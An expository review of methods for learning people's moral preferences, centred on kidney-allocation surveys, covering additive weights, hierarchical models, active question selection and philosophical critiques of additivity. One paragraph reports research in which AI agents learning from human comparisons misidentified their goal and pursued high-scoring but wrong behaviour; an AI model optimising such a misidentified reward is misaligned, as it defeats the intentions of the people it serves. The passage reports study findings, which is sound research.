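Freedman and colleagues' 2020 kidney-exchange study fitted weights both to whole profiles and to features, so it shows how much worse the fit is in a simple case when feature weights are assumed to add. In the opening poll, each of the 100 participants named four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured considering age and 10 opposed it. Health-related behaviour had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. Dependents came next with only 18 in favour, so the researchers kept just the first three features. They acknowledge that mentioning age as an example in the instructions probably raised its count.

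The three features had two values each, giving the eight profiles, and the main survey collected 8,092 choices between them. One fit gave every profile its own score, while the other calculated the score by adding one weight per feature. For each profile, Freedman and colleagues report *e* raised to its score, scaled so that the best profile is 1. The chance of choosing one patient over another is then the first patient's number divided by the sum of both patients' numbers.

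| Patient | Share of comparisons won | One score per profile | Added feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Age 30, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Age 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
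| Age 70, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The published table seems to list the figures in the last column against the wrong profiles. The order here is the one in which they multiply out correctly.)

Sums of weights become products on this scale. Heavy drinking multiplies a patient's figure by 0.132 and past cancer multiplies it by 0.291, so having both multiplies it by 0.038. In ordinary weights, being 70 instead of 30 lowers the patient's score by 2.42 points, heavy drinking by 2.03 and past cancer by 1.23.

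Three weights fit the answers almost as well as seven free scores. Both fits rank the patients identically, and their predictions are close. When the choice is between a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer, the separate scores predict that 66 percent of respondents will choose the older patient, and the added weights predict 70 percent. This is encouraging for additive rules, but the test is easy because a feature with two values leaves little room for anything complicated. Dividing 2.42 by forty years gives 0.06 points per year of age, but the survey doesn't show whether a 50-year-old's score would fall halfway between the scores for the two ages respondents saw.

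The researchers used the separate scores to break ties in the simulated exchange. In the simplest tie, a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients of type B each have a donor of type A. The first patient can swap donors with only one of the other two, and the scores determine which one.

Pairs joined and left the simulated pool every day, and half of all planned matches fell through. The researchers ran each version of the algorithm twenty times. The scores mattered mostly for hard-to-match pairs, those in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate whatever their profile.

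### One person, everyone, or both

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, so their model treats a split between two groups the same way as one person's hesitation. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) likewise criticizes the standard procedure for counting real differences between people as noise around a shared ranking.

Pooling respondents can have a large effect on the weights. Suppose half of all respondents choose the lighter drinker 95 percent of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 2.94, and the other half don't care about drinking and have a weight of zero. Together they choose the lighter drinker 72.5 percent of the time, and a pooled model gives a weight of 0.97. No respondent has that weight, and it is well below the average of the two weights, 1.47.

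Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this but needs many answers from everyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked each participant 60 kidney questions per session, over at least three sessions, and fitted individual weights for eight features. In their tests, neural networks each trained on one participant's answers made fewer prediction errors than a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers. The models also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

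A hierarchical model gives each person their own weights but assumes that these cluster around a group average. It estimates the average and the spread from everyone's answers at once. Suppose the average weight on a dependent is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between people. Taken alone, one respondent's few answers give an estimate of 1.10, with a standard error of 0.30. The group average and the respondent's answers are equally precise guides to that person's weight, so the model's estimate is halfway between them, at 0.80. If more answers reduce the standard error to 0.10 and still give 1.10, the model's estimate rises to 1.04.

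In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. They described each outcome by features such as how many old people or doctors were saved. Their model also learns which weights tend to be correlated across people. For example, people who give high priority to infants may also give high priority to pregnant women, so a person's answer about one helps the model estimate the weight they give the other.

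Kim and colleagues took groups of 4 to 128 respondents, fitted models to each person's first eight answers and predicted the next five. Eight answers are far too few to determine one person's weights on all those features. The model that treated each respondent separately did not improve as the groups grew, since other people's answers could not affect it. The hierarchical model improved, and Kim and colleagues report that it predicted better than both the separate and the pooled models.

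Borrowing from the group makes a respondent who disagrees with nearly everyone and answers only eight questions look more conventional than they are. The estimated spread between people can also mislead. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that most such models assume everyone is equally consistent, and that when people aren't, differences in consistency appear as differences in values. The European survey on integrated care dealt with this by estimating a consistency parameter for each respondent.

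### Predicting answers the model has not seen

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the answers used to fit it without learning anything that applies to new ones. Researchers therefore set some answers aside, fit the weights to the rest, and measure held-out accuracy, which is the share of the reserved answers that the model predicts correctly.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, ran this test on about 15 million Moral Machine decisions, holding out a fifth of the data. Simple weighted models did very well when trained on small samples but barely improved with more data. A neural network did badly on small samples but overtook them as the training data grew. Its lead showed that the simple models were missing something systematic, and adding principles about how the two groups differed, such as in age or sex,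 closed much of the gap. Held-out accuracy is therefore a good way to detect when a model misses predictable patterns in people's choices.

Accuracy is much worse at showing that the weights are right. It depends only on which patient the model favours in each pair, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged, although scoring the predicted probabilities would detect the difference. Even the ratio between weights can be wrong without lowering accuracy much. Suppose one rule values a dependent at four life-years and another at six, and a survey draws patients at random with gains of 1 to 30 years and 0 to 3 dependents. The two rules choose opposite patients in only about 4 percent of pairs. A small test could easily miss this difference, even though it would determine which patient in those pairs gets the kidney.

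Keswani and colleagues distinguish recovering a person's actual scoring function from mimicking its choices, two aims that accuracy doesn't tell apart. On kidney choices, Cousins and colleagues found that models built from simple decision rules matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models, so a weighted sum's high accuracy is weak evidence that people weigh and add. Kim and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the choices and found that respondents took longer over dilemmas where their model's predictions were less certain. This gives the model some support, but many other models would also predict slow answers to close questions.

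The held-out questions also come from the same survey as the rest. If two features always occur together in the survey, a model that gives weight to the wrong one will pass the test but fail on patients who have only one of them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in AI agents that learn their goals from people's comparisons. Irrelevant features and noisy answers made the agents more likely to learn the wrong goal. Pursuing that goal led them into situations unlike their training data, where their predicted scores were high but their true scores were low.

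The answers used to fit the weights can themselves be wrong. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. More than 99 percent of the 649 people who saw it chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues' weighted model and their neural network both predicted the opposite, which would lower their measured accuracy, but the researchers suspect that the data are at fault.

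## Choosing the next question

Comparison surveys usually ask only about ten questions, to avoid tiring people, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020). Ten random questions reveal little about a long list of weights. *Active learning* reduces the number of questions needed by choosing each new one based on the earlier answers.

The simplest method is a binary search. Suppose a respondent values one dependent at between 0 and 16 life-years. The researcher starts at the midpoint, with a choice between a patient who has one dependent and a patient who has none but would gain 8 more years. If the respondent picks the patient with the dependent, the value lies between 8 and 16, and the next question uses 12 years. Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it to one year.

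One wrong answer can make the search end at the wrong value. Suppose a dependent is worth 3 years to this person, but they misread the first question and pick the patient with the dependent. The remaining questions will use 12, 10 and 9 years. The person answers all three correctly and the search ends at 8 to 9 years, as it would have for any true value below 8. No later question tests a value below 8, so the search can't correct the error. Such mistakes may be common. With the weights used earlier, 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependent, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 43 percent chance of a wrong answer to the first question.

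*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) extends the search to many features by narrowing down one weight at a time. To deal with mistakes, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If 15 percent of answers are wrong, a majority of five will be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. When the answers split almost evenly, the algorithm treats the value in the question as close to the true weight and stops searching for that weight. But five repetitions make the survey five times as long, and someone who remembers a question may repeat the same mistake.

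The choice of questions can affect whether a researcher learns the weights, as well as how quickly. If one patient in every pair is better on everything, the answers will never show how people make trade-offs. Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher who can choose the pairs can recover the weights to any desired precision.

### Near-ties, disagreement and cuts

With several features, a computer can look for the question whose answer it is least able to predict, since there is no single range to halve. It fits weights to the answers so far, generates many random pairs of patients, and asks about the pair whose scores are closest. This pair lies near the *decision boundary*, where the predicted choice switches from one patient to the other. For example, if the current weights make a dependent worth five life-years, a good question compares a patient with one more dependent to a patient with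 five more life-years. The computer then refits the weights and repeats.

Two patients' scores can be close because the weights are still uncertain, in which case the answer will help, or because the patients are almost identical, in which case the answer will be close to random. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, warn that selecting by uncertainty alone can lead to asking one noisy question after another. The method can also start slowly, probably because the first estimates of the weights put the boundary in the wrong place. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, on a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, uncertainty-based selection lagged at first and caught up later.

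Houlsby and colleagues' own method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), distinguishes uncertain weights from noisy answers. The computer keeps many candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. For every possible question, it calculates

BALD score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the respondent picks Patient A, and H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for an even chance. A question scores highly if each candidate strongly predicts one answer but the candidates differ on which, so that the overall prediction is uncertain.

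For example, suppose each life-year is worth 0.5 points and there are two equally likely candidates. A dependent is worth 2 life-years under one and 10 under the other.

| What Patient A has, compared with B | Chance of A if a dependent is worth 2 years | Chance of A if a dependent is worth 10 years | H of the average | Average H | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more dependent, six fewer years | 12% | 88% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
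| One more month of life | 51% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ten more years of life | 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

If the computer selected questions by uncertainty alone, it would rate the first two equally, although only the first can distinguish between the candidates. If the respondent picks A in the first question, the probability that a dependent is worth 10 years rises from 50 to 88 percent. If they later pick B in the same comparison, it falls back to 50 percent. A mistaken answer therefore skews the computer's estimate for a while but never permanently rules out the correct value.

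BALD looks only one question ahead, because the best whole sequence is usually too hard to compute. It also aims to learn every weight, even those that don't matter in practice. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises this because uncertainty about a model's parameters can differ from uncertainty about the predictions people need. In a kidney survey, BALD might choose several questions about a feature that hardly varies among real patients.

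Cutting-plane methods treat each answer as a constraint. The earlier choice of a patient with two dependents, for example, implied 2*d* > 10*y* + 5*w*, where *w* is the weight on a year of waiting. If the three weights are positive and add up to 1, the possible combinations form a triangle, and this constraint rules out everything on one side of a straight line across it. For a good question, the line runs through the middle of the remaining area, so either answer removes a large part. For a random question, the line may cut off only a corner or miss the remaining area altogether. With two features, the possible weights form a line segment instead of a triangle, and the method becomes a binary search.

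A strict cut, like a binary search, cannot recover from a wrong answer, so researchers usually soften it. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a version by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong. Another option is to move each line back by a small margin, so that it rules out only the weights that clearly contradict the answer.

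All of these methods can produce questions that are informative in theory but hard for people to answer. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they are so different that there is little basis for comparing them. Their algorithm therefore favours pairs that are moderately different.

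### When random questions do as well

Keswani and colleagues compared BALD and the near-tie method with random questions in their 2024 simulations. The simulated respondents considered 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 questions. For each set-up, the researchers simulated 50 respondents, fitted additive weights to their answers and measured how many of 1,000 new choices the weights predicted correctly. When respondents added up fixed weights and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every case. The researchers then dropped these assumptions one at a time.

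| What the simulated respondents did | Active learning did better | Active learning did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their weights partway through | With five features (mainly BALD), or after a mild change | With ten features and a large, late change |
| Followed if-then rules | With many features, slightly (BALD) | With few features |
| Let the importance of one feature depend on another | With few such interactions | With many |
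| Used features missing from the survey | With few missing | With many missing |
| Made random errors when comparing scores | BALD, even with large errors | Near-tie method, with large errors |
| Used slightly different weights for each question | With very little variation | At almost every level of variation |

Some respondents changed their minds by dropping every feature except the one they had cared about most, some went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to completely new weights. With five features, BALD on average overtook random questioning within 20 questions, even after a complete switch. With ten features, both active methods performed the same as or worse than random questioning for the rest of the survey. Out-of-date answers distort the fitted weights under any method, but an active method also uses them to choose new questions, so it may keep testing trade-offs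 that the person no longer cares about.

The last two rows of the table both involve noise, but their results are very different. A respondent with fixed weights who sometimes misjudges a comparison still has a definite trade-off between dependents and life-years, and BALD can narrow down its value. If the trade-off itself varies from one question to the next, there is no precise value to find, and a carefully chosen question is little better than a random one. A researcher may not be able to tell from a single session which kind of respondent they have.

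Active learning is a good choice when there are few features, the model roughly matches how people decide, and the weights people give those features stay stable. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that real moral preferences may be more complex than those they simulated, so their results show which conditions to check, but not how often real surveys meet them.

### Cutting planes followed by sieving

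Cutting planes tend to narrow the weights quickly, but nobody can predict how many questions they will take, and progress can stall when a researcher wants high precision. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) follows them with a second method that has a guaranteed limit on the number of questions.

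The first phase starts from equal weights. After each answer, the computer finds the *analytic centre* of the remaining weights, which is the point that maximises the product of its margins from all the boundaries. It then constructs two options that score equally at that centre and differ in the direction where the remaining weights are most spread out. Choosing either option cuts the remaining weights roughly across their longest dimension. Respondents can also answer "too close to call", which leaves only a thin band of weights around the cut. The computer keeps the two options a set distance apart where possible and avoids extreme ones.

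The second phase, *sieving*, turns the search for weights into a search for a favourite option. Suppose a person's weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.6, and they can choose any option whose squared feature values add up to 1. The option (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, while (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and (1, 0) scores 0.8. The favourite always has the same proportions as the weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights.

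The computer begins with a fine grid of options, which contains millions when there are six features, and discards those that the first phase ruled out. It then picks a small random sample and asks the person enough pairwise questions to sort the sample from best to worst. Using the sorted list, the computer can discard options the person has never seen if they could not beat the top one under any weights that fit the answers. On average, each round of basic sieving removes at least half of the remaining options. When only a few are left, the person compares them directly to find the favourite.

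If *d* is the number of features and ε is the largest acceptable error in the weights, the expected number of questions grows no faster than

*d*² × log²(1/ε) × log(*d* × log(1/ε))

plus the fixed number of questions in the first phase. Doubling the number of features therefore raises the limit a little more than fourfold. Ge and colleagues' algorithm, which Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search, has a better limit, proportional to *d* × log(*d*/ε). This is close to the best that any method can achieve. The case for the two-phase algorithm therefore has to rest on how it performs, particularly when people make mistakes, because the guarantee assumes error-free answers.

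Zilberstein and colleagues ran simulations with six features, testing every algorithm on the same 20 random sets of weights at each level of precision. Random questions never reached the target within the limit of 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at high precision, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone, and fewer than minimax regret, an older method designed to limit the worst-case loss from a wrong recommendation. Attribute-wise binary search needed about as many questions as the combination.

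The difference appeared when the researchers added random errors to the scores. Attribute-wise binary search deteriorated the most, and the two-phase algorithm had 30 percent less error. As described at the start of the section, a search that discards half the range after a wrong answer has trouble recovering. Cutting planes alone also held up well, so the improvement may not come from sieving.

Zilberstein and colleagues report that at the highest noise level, even the more robust methods had errors of up to about 0.35, compared with a target of 0.05. The simulated mistakes were also fairly mild, since people could choose wrongly only when two options had similar scores. Every simulated person had fixed, additive weights, so the results do not cover the conditions in which Keswani and colleagues found that active learning lost its advantage. In a later, small heart-transplant study with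 real people, the algorithm took a practical number of questions, about 40 per person.

### A test on COVID-19 triage

In a simulation, researchers can check a result against the true weights, but nobody knows a real person's true weights. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston and colleagues therefore had each participant judge the final recommendations. The researchers asked which policy a hospital should use to allocate critical care beds when it has too few.

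They tested the method of Vayanos and colleagues, which aims for a good recommendation rather than exact weights. If every plausible set of weights already favours the same policy, measuring the weights more precisely would not improve the recommendation. For each possible question, the computer works out the least helpful answer a person could give and the least favourable weights that would still fit all their answers. It then asks the question that guarantees the best recommendation in this worst case. The method also allows for a limited total amount of error in the answers.

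Johnston and colleagues used British data from spring and early summer 2020 to simulate 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days spent waiting. Participants compared the policies' results, including life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. Half answered the random questions first, and everyone solved three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The computer then used the same procedure to recommend one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two policies.

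Of the 193 participants in the final sample, 155 preferred one policy over the other. Of those, 94 chose the policy based on the robust questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions, a statistically significant gap of about 21 percentage points. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, differences between participants cannot explain the gap.

The result is good evidence that selecting questions carefully can help when each person answers only ten. The benefit was modest, because about two in five of the participants who had a preference preferred the policy that random questions produced. Participants compared only two of the 25 policies, so neither was necessarily their favourite. The sample was mostly young and white, and about half said they worked in healthcare. The survey took six and a half minutes on average, so participants' views had little time to change.

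### Safeguards

A researcher can protect against the failures of active learning, with some loss of efficiency, by repeating a few questions, spaced well apart. Keswani and colleagues cite kidney data in which people departed from their usual answer to some repeated questions 10 to 18 percent of the time. Repeating questions helps a researcher estimate how much error to allow for. Johnston and colleagues had no way to check their allowance, so they set it cautiously high. The repeated questions should include some easy ones, because almost anyone may waver on a near-tie, but a reversal on an easy question suggests inattention or a change of mind. If early answers seem unreliable, the algorithm can give more weight to recent ones.

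Including some random questions in the survey helps reveal mistakes in the model. An algorithm that chooses questions on the assumption that every dependent counts equally may never test whether the second matters less than the first, but random pairs sometimes will. Random questions also make the data more useful later, because answers to questions chosen for one model can be a poor basis for fitting another. A researcher who wants to try if-then rules instead of weights will need some answers to questions that were chosen independently of the first model.

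The weights should be tested on a separate set of random questions that are not used to fit them or to select other questions. The questions the algorithm chooses make a poor test because many are near-ties, which even the correct weights would often predict wrongly. Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten random questions after the algorithm had finished. Pooling these answers across participants can show how well the method works, but ten answers are too few to judge one person's weights. If the weights predict someone's choices correctly 80 percent of the time, they will still get six or fewer out of ten right in about one test in eight.

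## When people do not weigh and add

Most of the methods described so far assume that a respondent gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up. Many people instead use *decision heuristics*, rules that ignore part of the information to make a choice easier. Weights fitted to their answers may still predict most of their choices, but can be badly wrong about what those people care about.

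### Four departures from a weighted sum

Suppose someone thinks that having dependents is worth five extra years of life, however many there are. If the patients in a survey have zero, one or two dependents, this person values those numbers of dependents at 0, 5 and 5 life-years. The straight line that fits these values best rises by 2.5 years per dependent, which is too little for the first dependent and too much for the second. The person would choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would gain four more years, but the linear model predicts the opposite choice. For a patient with six dependents, the model would add 15 life-years, three times as many as the person would.

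Another person counts how many features favour each patient and ignores the size of each advantage. Consider three patients:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 4 |

A beats B on life-years and dependents, B beats C on life-years and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. A person who chooses whichever option is better on more features therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores for A, B, and C can reproduce all three choices, so at least one of them must count as a mistake under a linear model.

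Fitting the model would also produce an exchange rate that the person doesn't have. If a survey draws each feature's value at random from the three in the table, every feature influences the count equally, so the fitted weights make one step on any feature worth one step on any other. A dependent then appears to be worth ten life-years. If the survey had offered gains of 5, 10 and 15 years, the same person would have appeared to value a dependent at five life-years.

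Some people choose by the feature they consider most important and use the next one only to break ties. Suppose someone compares life-years first and dependents second. If a survey states gains in whole years and no patient has more than three dependents, a rule that gives 4 points per year and 1 per dependent reproduces every choice, because one extra year always outweighs three dependents. No question from that survey could reveal that the rule is wrong. Yet the rule implies that five dependents outweigh a year of life, which the person would deny.

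When features interact, meaning that one changes how much another counts, an additive model can put weight on a feature the respondent doesn't value in itself. Suppose half the patients in a survey are under 50, and half of each age group have one dependent while the rest have none. A respondent counts a dependent as ten life-years if the patient is under 50, ignores dependents otherwise, and doesn't care about age itself. The closest additive score counts a dependent as five life-years at any age and being under 50 as another five. If a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old have no dependents and differ only in age, the model would score the younger one higher, though the respondent is indifferent.

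### Twenty people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues heard versions of these rules when they interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation. They recruited the participants online between January and July 2024. The group was mostly female and mostly liberal, and nobody gave an age above 53, so it doesn't represent the American public. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee as a community member and proposing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count and then talked through three choices.

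The researchers tailored the first choice to each person by trading off two features that the person had called relevant. For example, one patient might have three dependents and have waited one year, while the other had no dependents and had waited seven. The other two choices were the same for everyone and described six features: life-years gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, waiting time and past serious crimes. Fourteen people chose Patient A in one of these, where A had one more dependent, would gain about five more years and had a healthier weight, while Patient B had waited two years longer and could work more hours. Twelve people chose A in the other, where A had a dependent and would gain ten years, while B had no dependents and would gain twenty.

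Participants usually began by narrowing the list of features to consider. Most ignored working hours, and seven dismissed differences that seemed small. One of these seven ignored the two-year gap in waiting time and considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Four participants counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years, which the interviewer had told them is the average life expectancy on dialysis.

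When the remaining features conflicted, eight people settled a case on a single feature, though not always the same one. Choosing between the ten-year and twenty-year patients, one participant decided by life-years, while another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and made the opposite choice, picking the patient who had waited longest. Four people counted points instead. One of them gave A three points and B two, and added that dependents and life-years, which both favoured A, deserved more weight. Two participants described interactions between features, saying that child dependents matter only when the children or the patient is young.

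These accounts show that people use a variety of rules, but not how common each rule is. Many participants said they weighed and added, but some confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. Each person also made only three choices, all deliberately hard, which is too few to check whether their stated rule predicts their next choice.

Participants disagreed about whether a machine's detachment would be good. One liked the idea that a computer could do the "cold math" and spare people the guilt. Three others worried about their own biases, such as valuing dependents because of their experience as parents, and hoped AI would be more objective. But four feared losing the human element, and one of them said an AI with no empathy for a person's life would be "the scariest". Others mentioned errors and bias against marginalised groups. Six people said a human should make the final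 decision.

### Editing the features before adding them

Cousins and colleagues developed a model that can learn rules like these from a person's choices. It works in two stages. An *editing rule* for each feature converts the feature's value into points. The points can rise steadily, level off, jump at a threshold or stay at zero, as long as they never change direction. A fixed rule then compares the two patients' totals:

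P(A over B) = S(sum over features of [points for A's value − points for B's value])

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, such as the one in the Bradley-Terry model. If every editing rule is a straight line, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. For the person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the editing rule gives 0 points for no dependents and 5 points for either one or two. The model can also include a *context* feature that changes the editing rules for the other features, so that dependents can count for younger patients but not for older ones.

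Cousins and colleagues derive this formula from axioms about how a person's choices fit together:

- Swapping the order in which the survey presents two patients makes no difference.
- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some possible rival exists against whom the patient would win with that probability. This is a technical condition that rules out gaps.
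- The effect of changing two features of a patient follows from the effects of changing each one separately.

The axioms about order, chains of choices and gaps imply that every patient has a score and that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the axiom about changing two features makes the score a sum of separately edited features. The model allows interactions by using a weaker version of that axiom, which exempts the context features. The person who counts favourable features violates the axiom about chains, because after choosing A over B and B over C, they sometimes choose A over C and sometimes, as in the table of three patients, C over A.

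To test the model, Cousins and colleagues used the kidney choices collected by Boerstler and colleagues. A typical participant had given more than 300 usable answers. They fitted a separate model to 70 percent of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. They also simulated five people who followed heuristics from the interviews. One alternative they tried was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines many such trees.

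| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | 5 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The linear model did practically as well as the two-stage model on real people, perhaps partly because most features had only three possible values, which leaves little room for a curve. The two-stage model had a clearer lead on the simulated people, but it did no better than the linear model or the neural network on the simulated person who simply counted favourable features, as the axioms would lead us to expect.

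The main benefit of the two-stage model is that it describes in more detail how someone chooses. For one real participant, the learned rules gave the first dependent far more points than the second, and counted extra decades of life only if the patient had no dependents. The linear model showed only that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. Its accuracy for this person was 76 percent and the two-stage model's was 78 percent, a difference too small to show which description is right. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that studies with real users still need to test whether people understand and trust the learned rules.

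### Testing on an invented population

*AllotNet* (November 2026) uses only simulated people, because the project has no usable answers from real participants yet. Its model, which is meant to learn how people would allocate humanitarian aid, contains eight sets of linear weights. Each set covers seven ethical criteria and other features, such as which group a recipient belongs to. A small neural network blends the eight sets for each respondent, based on details such as country, language and time taken to answer. A separate network can add non-linear corrections, but a strong penalty keeps them small.

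Before training the model, the project wrote down the values of an invented population with eight moral types and some deliberate biases. It then generated 98 million usable choices from this population and trained the model on them without giving it those values. The model ranked the seven criteria in the correct order of importance. It also sorted people into types fairly well, scoring 0.67 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted only 71 percent of individual choices, but the invented people chose partly at random, so no model could have done much better.

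A fitting method that can't recover known weights from 98 million choices is unlikely to recover unknown ones from a few thousand, so failing such a test would be a good reason to reject it. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the invented people scored options by adding up weighted features, and the model had one set of weights for each of their eight types. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method works for people who use thresholds or count favourable features, which is the first limitation listed in the paper. It also can't show that real people hold any of these values. The real study is expected to collect only several thousand comparisons per group of respondents, too few to estimate the non-linear corrections, so the plan is to compare the model with a simpler hierarchical one.

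Simulations are more informative when they break the model's assumptions. Cousins and colleagues' simulated people did this for the linear model, and the simulations of active learning did it for question selection. A similar test of *AllotNet* would add simulated people who use thresholds and check whether the fitted weights show any sign of a problem.

### The additive fallacy

Some philosophers argue that adding up weights would be a mistake even if everyone did it. Value is additive if the value of a whole always equals the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* recounts that G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming this. A familiar counterexample is a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use separately.

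In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised a common method in ethics that he calls the contrast argument. A philosopher describes two cases that differ in a single factor, such as whether someone kills a person or lets them die. The philosopher concludes that the factor never matters in itself if the cases seem equally bad, and that it always matters if one seems worse. Both conclusions assume that the factor contributes the same amount in every case. But suppose the person who dies was trying to murder you. Pushing them off a cliff in self-defence may be no worse than failing to warn them that they are about to step off it, even if killing is usually much worse than letting die.

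A survey question that varies one feature and keeps the rest equal has the same structure as a contrast argument. Randomising the other features only partly solves the problem, because it gives the feature's average effect across the survey's cases, and the effect in a particular case could be larger, absent or reversed.

Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons* is the more general view that a consideration can favour an action in one case and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another. Enjoying an activity is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment, if anything, makes the torture worse. A holist can agree that having a dependent counted in one patient's favour and still deny that dependents have the same weight in every case.

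The relevant factors might also depend on which options are being compared. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees may have had something similar in mind when they gave waiting time more importance because the patients were close on other features. (A weighted sum could also explain this, since any feature is more likely to decide the matter when the others nearly cancel out.) If Temkin's idea is right, the problem is worse than an interaction between two features of the same patient, because a patient's score is supposed to stay the same whoever they are compared with, and there may be no such score.

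One reply is that a formula can include interactions between features. To fit the respondent who counts dependents only for patients under 50, the formula needs one extra term, worth ten life-years when a patient is under 50 and has a dependent. But ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and one person's answers can't determine that many weights. If any feature can alter the importance of any other, as holists think, even a very long list of terms may be incomplete.

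Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that how good something is overall is the sum of its good and bad features. His argument starts from what people value for its own sake, such as being free from pain. For the kidney survey, this suggests that an interaction may mean the survey describes the wrong features. The respondent who counts dependents only for younger patients might really care about small children losing a parent. If the survey listed the number of small children, that number might have a constant weight. Researchers would still have to find the right description, and may not be able to for every interaction.

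Defenders of weights can also limit them to one domain. A hospital only needs to know how much having dependents should count when choosing among the patients on its waiting list. Holists say that a consideration's importance can change with the circumstances, but it could still be fairly stable where the circumstances are similar. The drawback is that the weights may not carry over to other decisions; for example, a weight on past drinking that people endorse for allocating kidneys might be wrong for livers.

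The most modest defence of weights is that they are useful approximations. The linear model's accuracy of about 90 percent on real kidney choices supports this for patients like those in the surveys, but its errors may fall repeatedly on the same kinds of patient, such as those with large families. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system apply a person's if-then rules first and use a weighted sum only when the rules don't settle the case, which could avoid some of these errors.

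## From single cases to whole policies

A model could predict every choice a person makes between two patients and still miss what that person wants from a transplant system. Suppose a respondent thinks older patients should receive about 30 percent of kidneys. A survey shows them pairs of patients who differ only in age and asks who should get the kidney. The right choice in each pair depends on who gets the other kidneys, so the respondent picks the younger patient in about 70 percent of pairs and the older one in the rest to reach that share.

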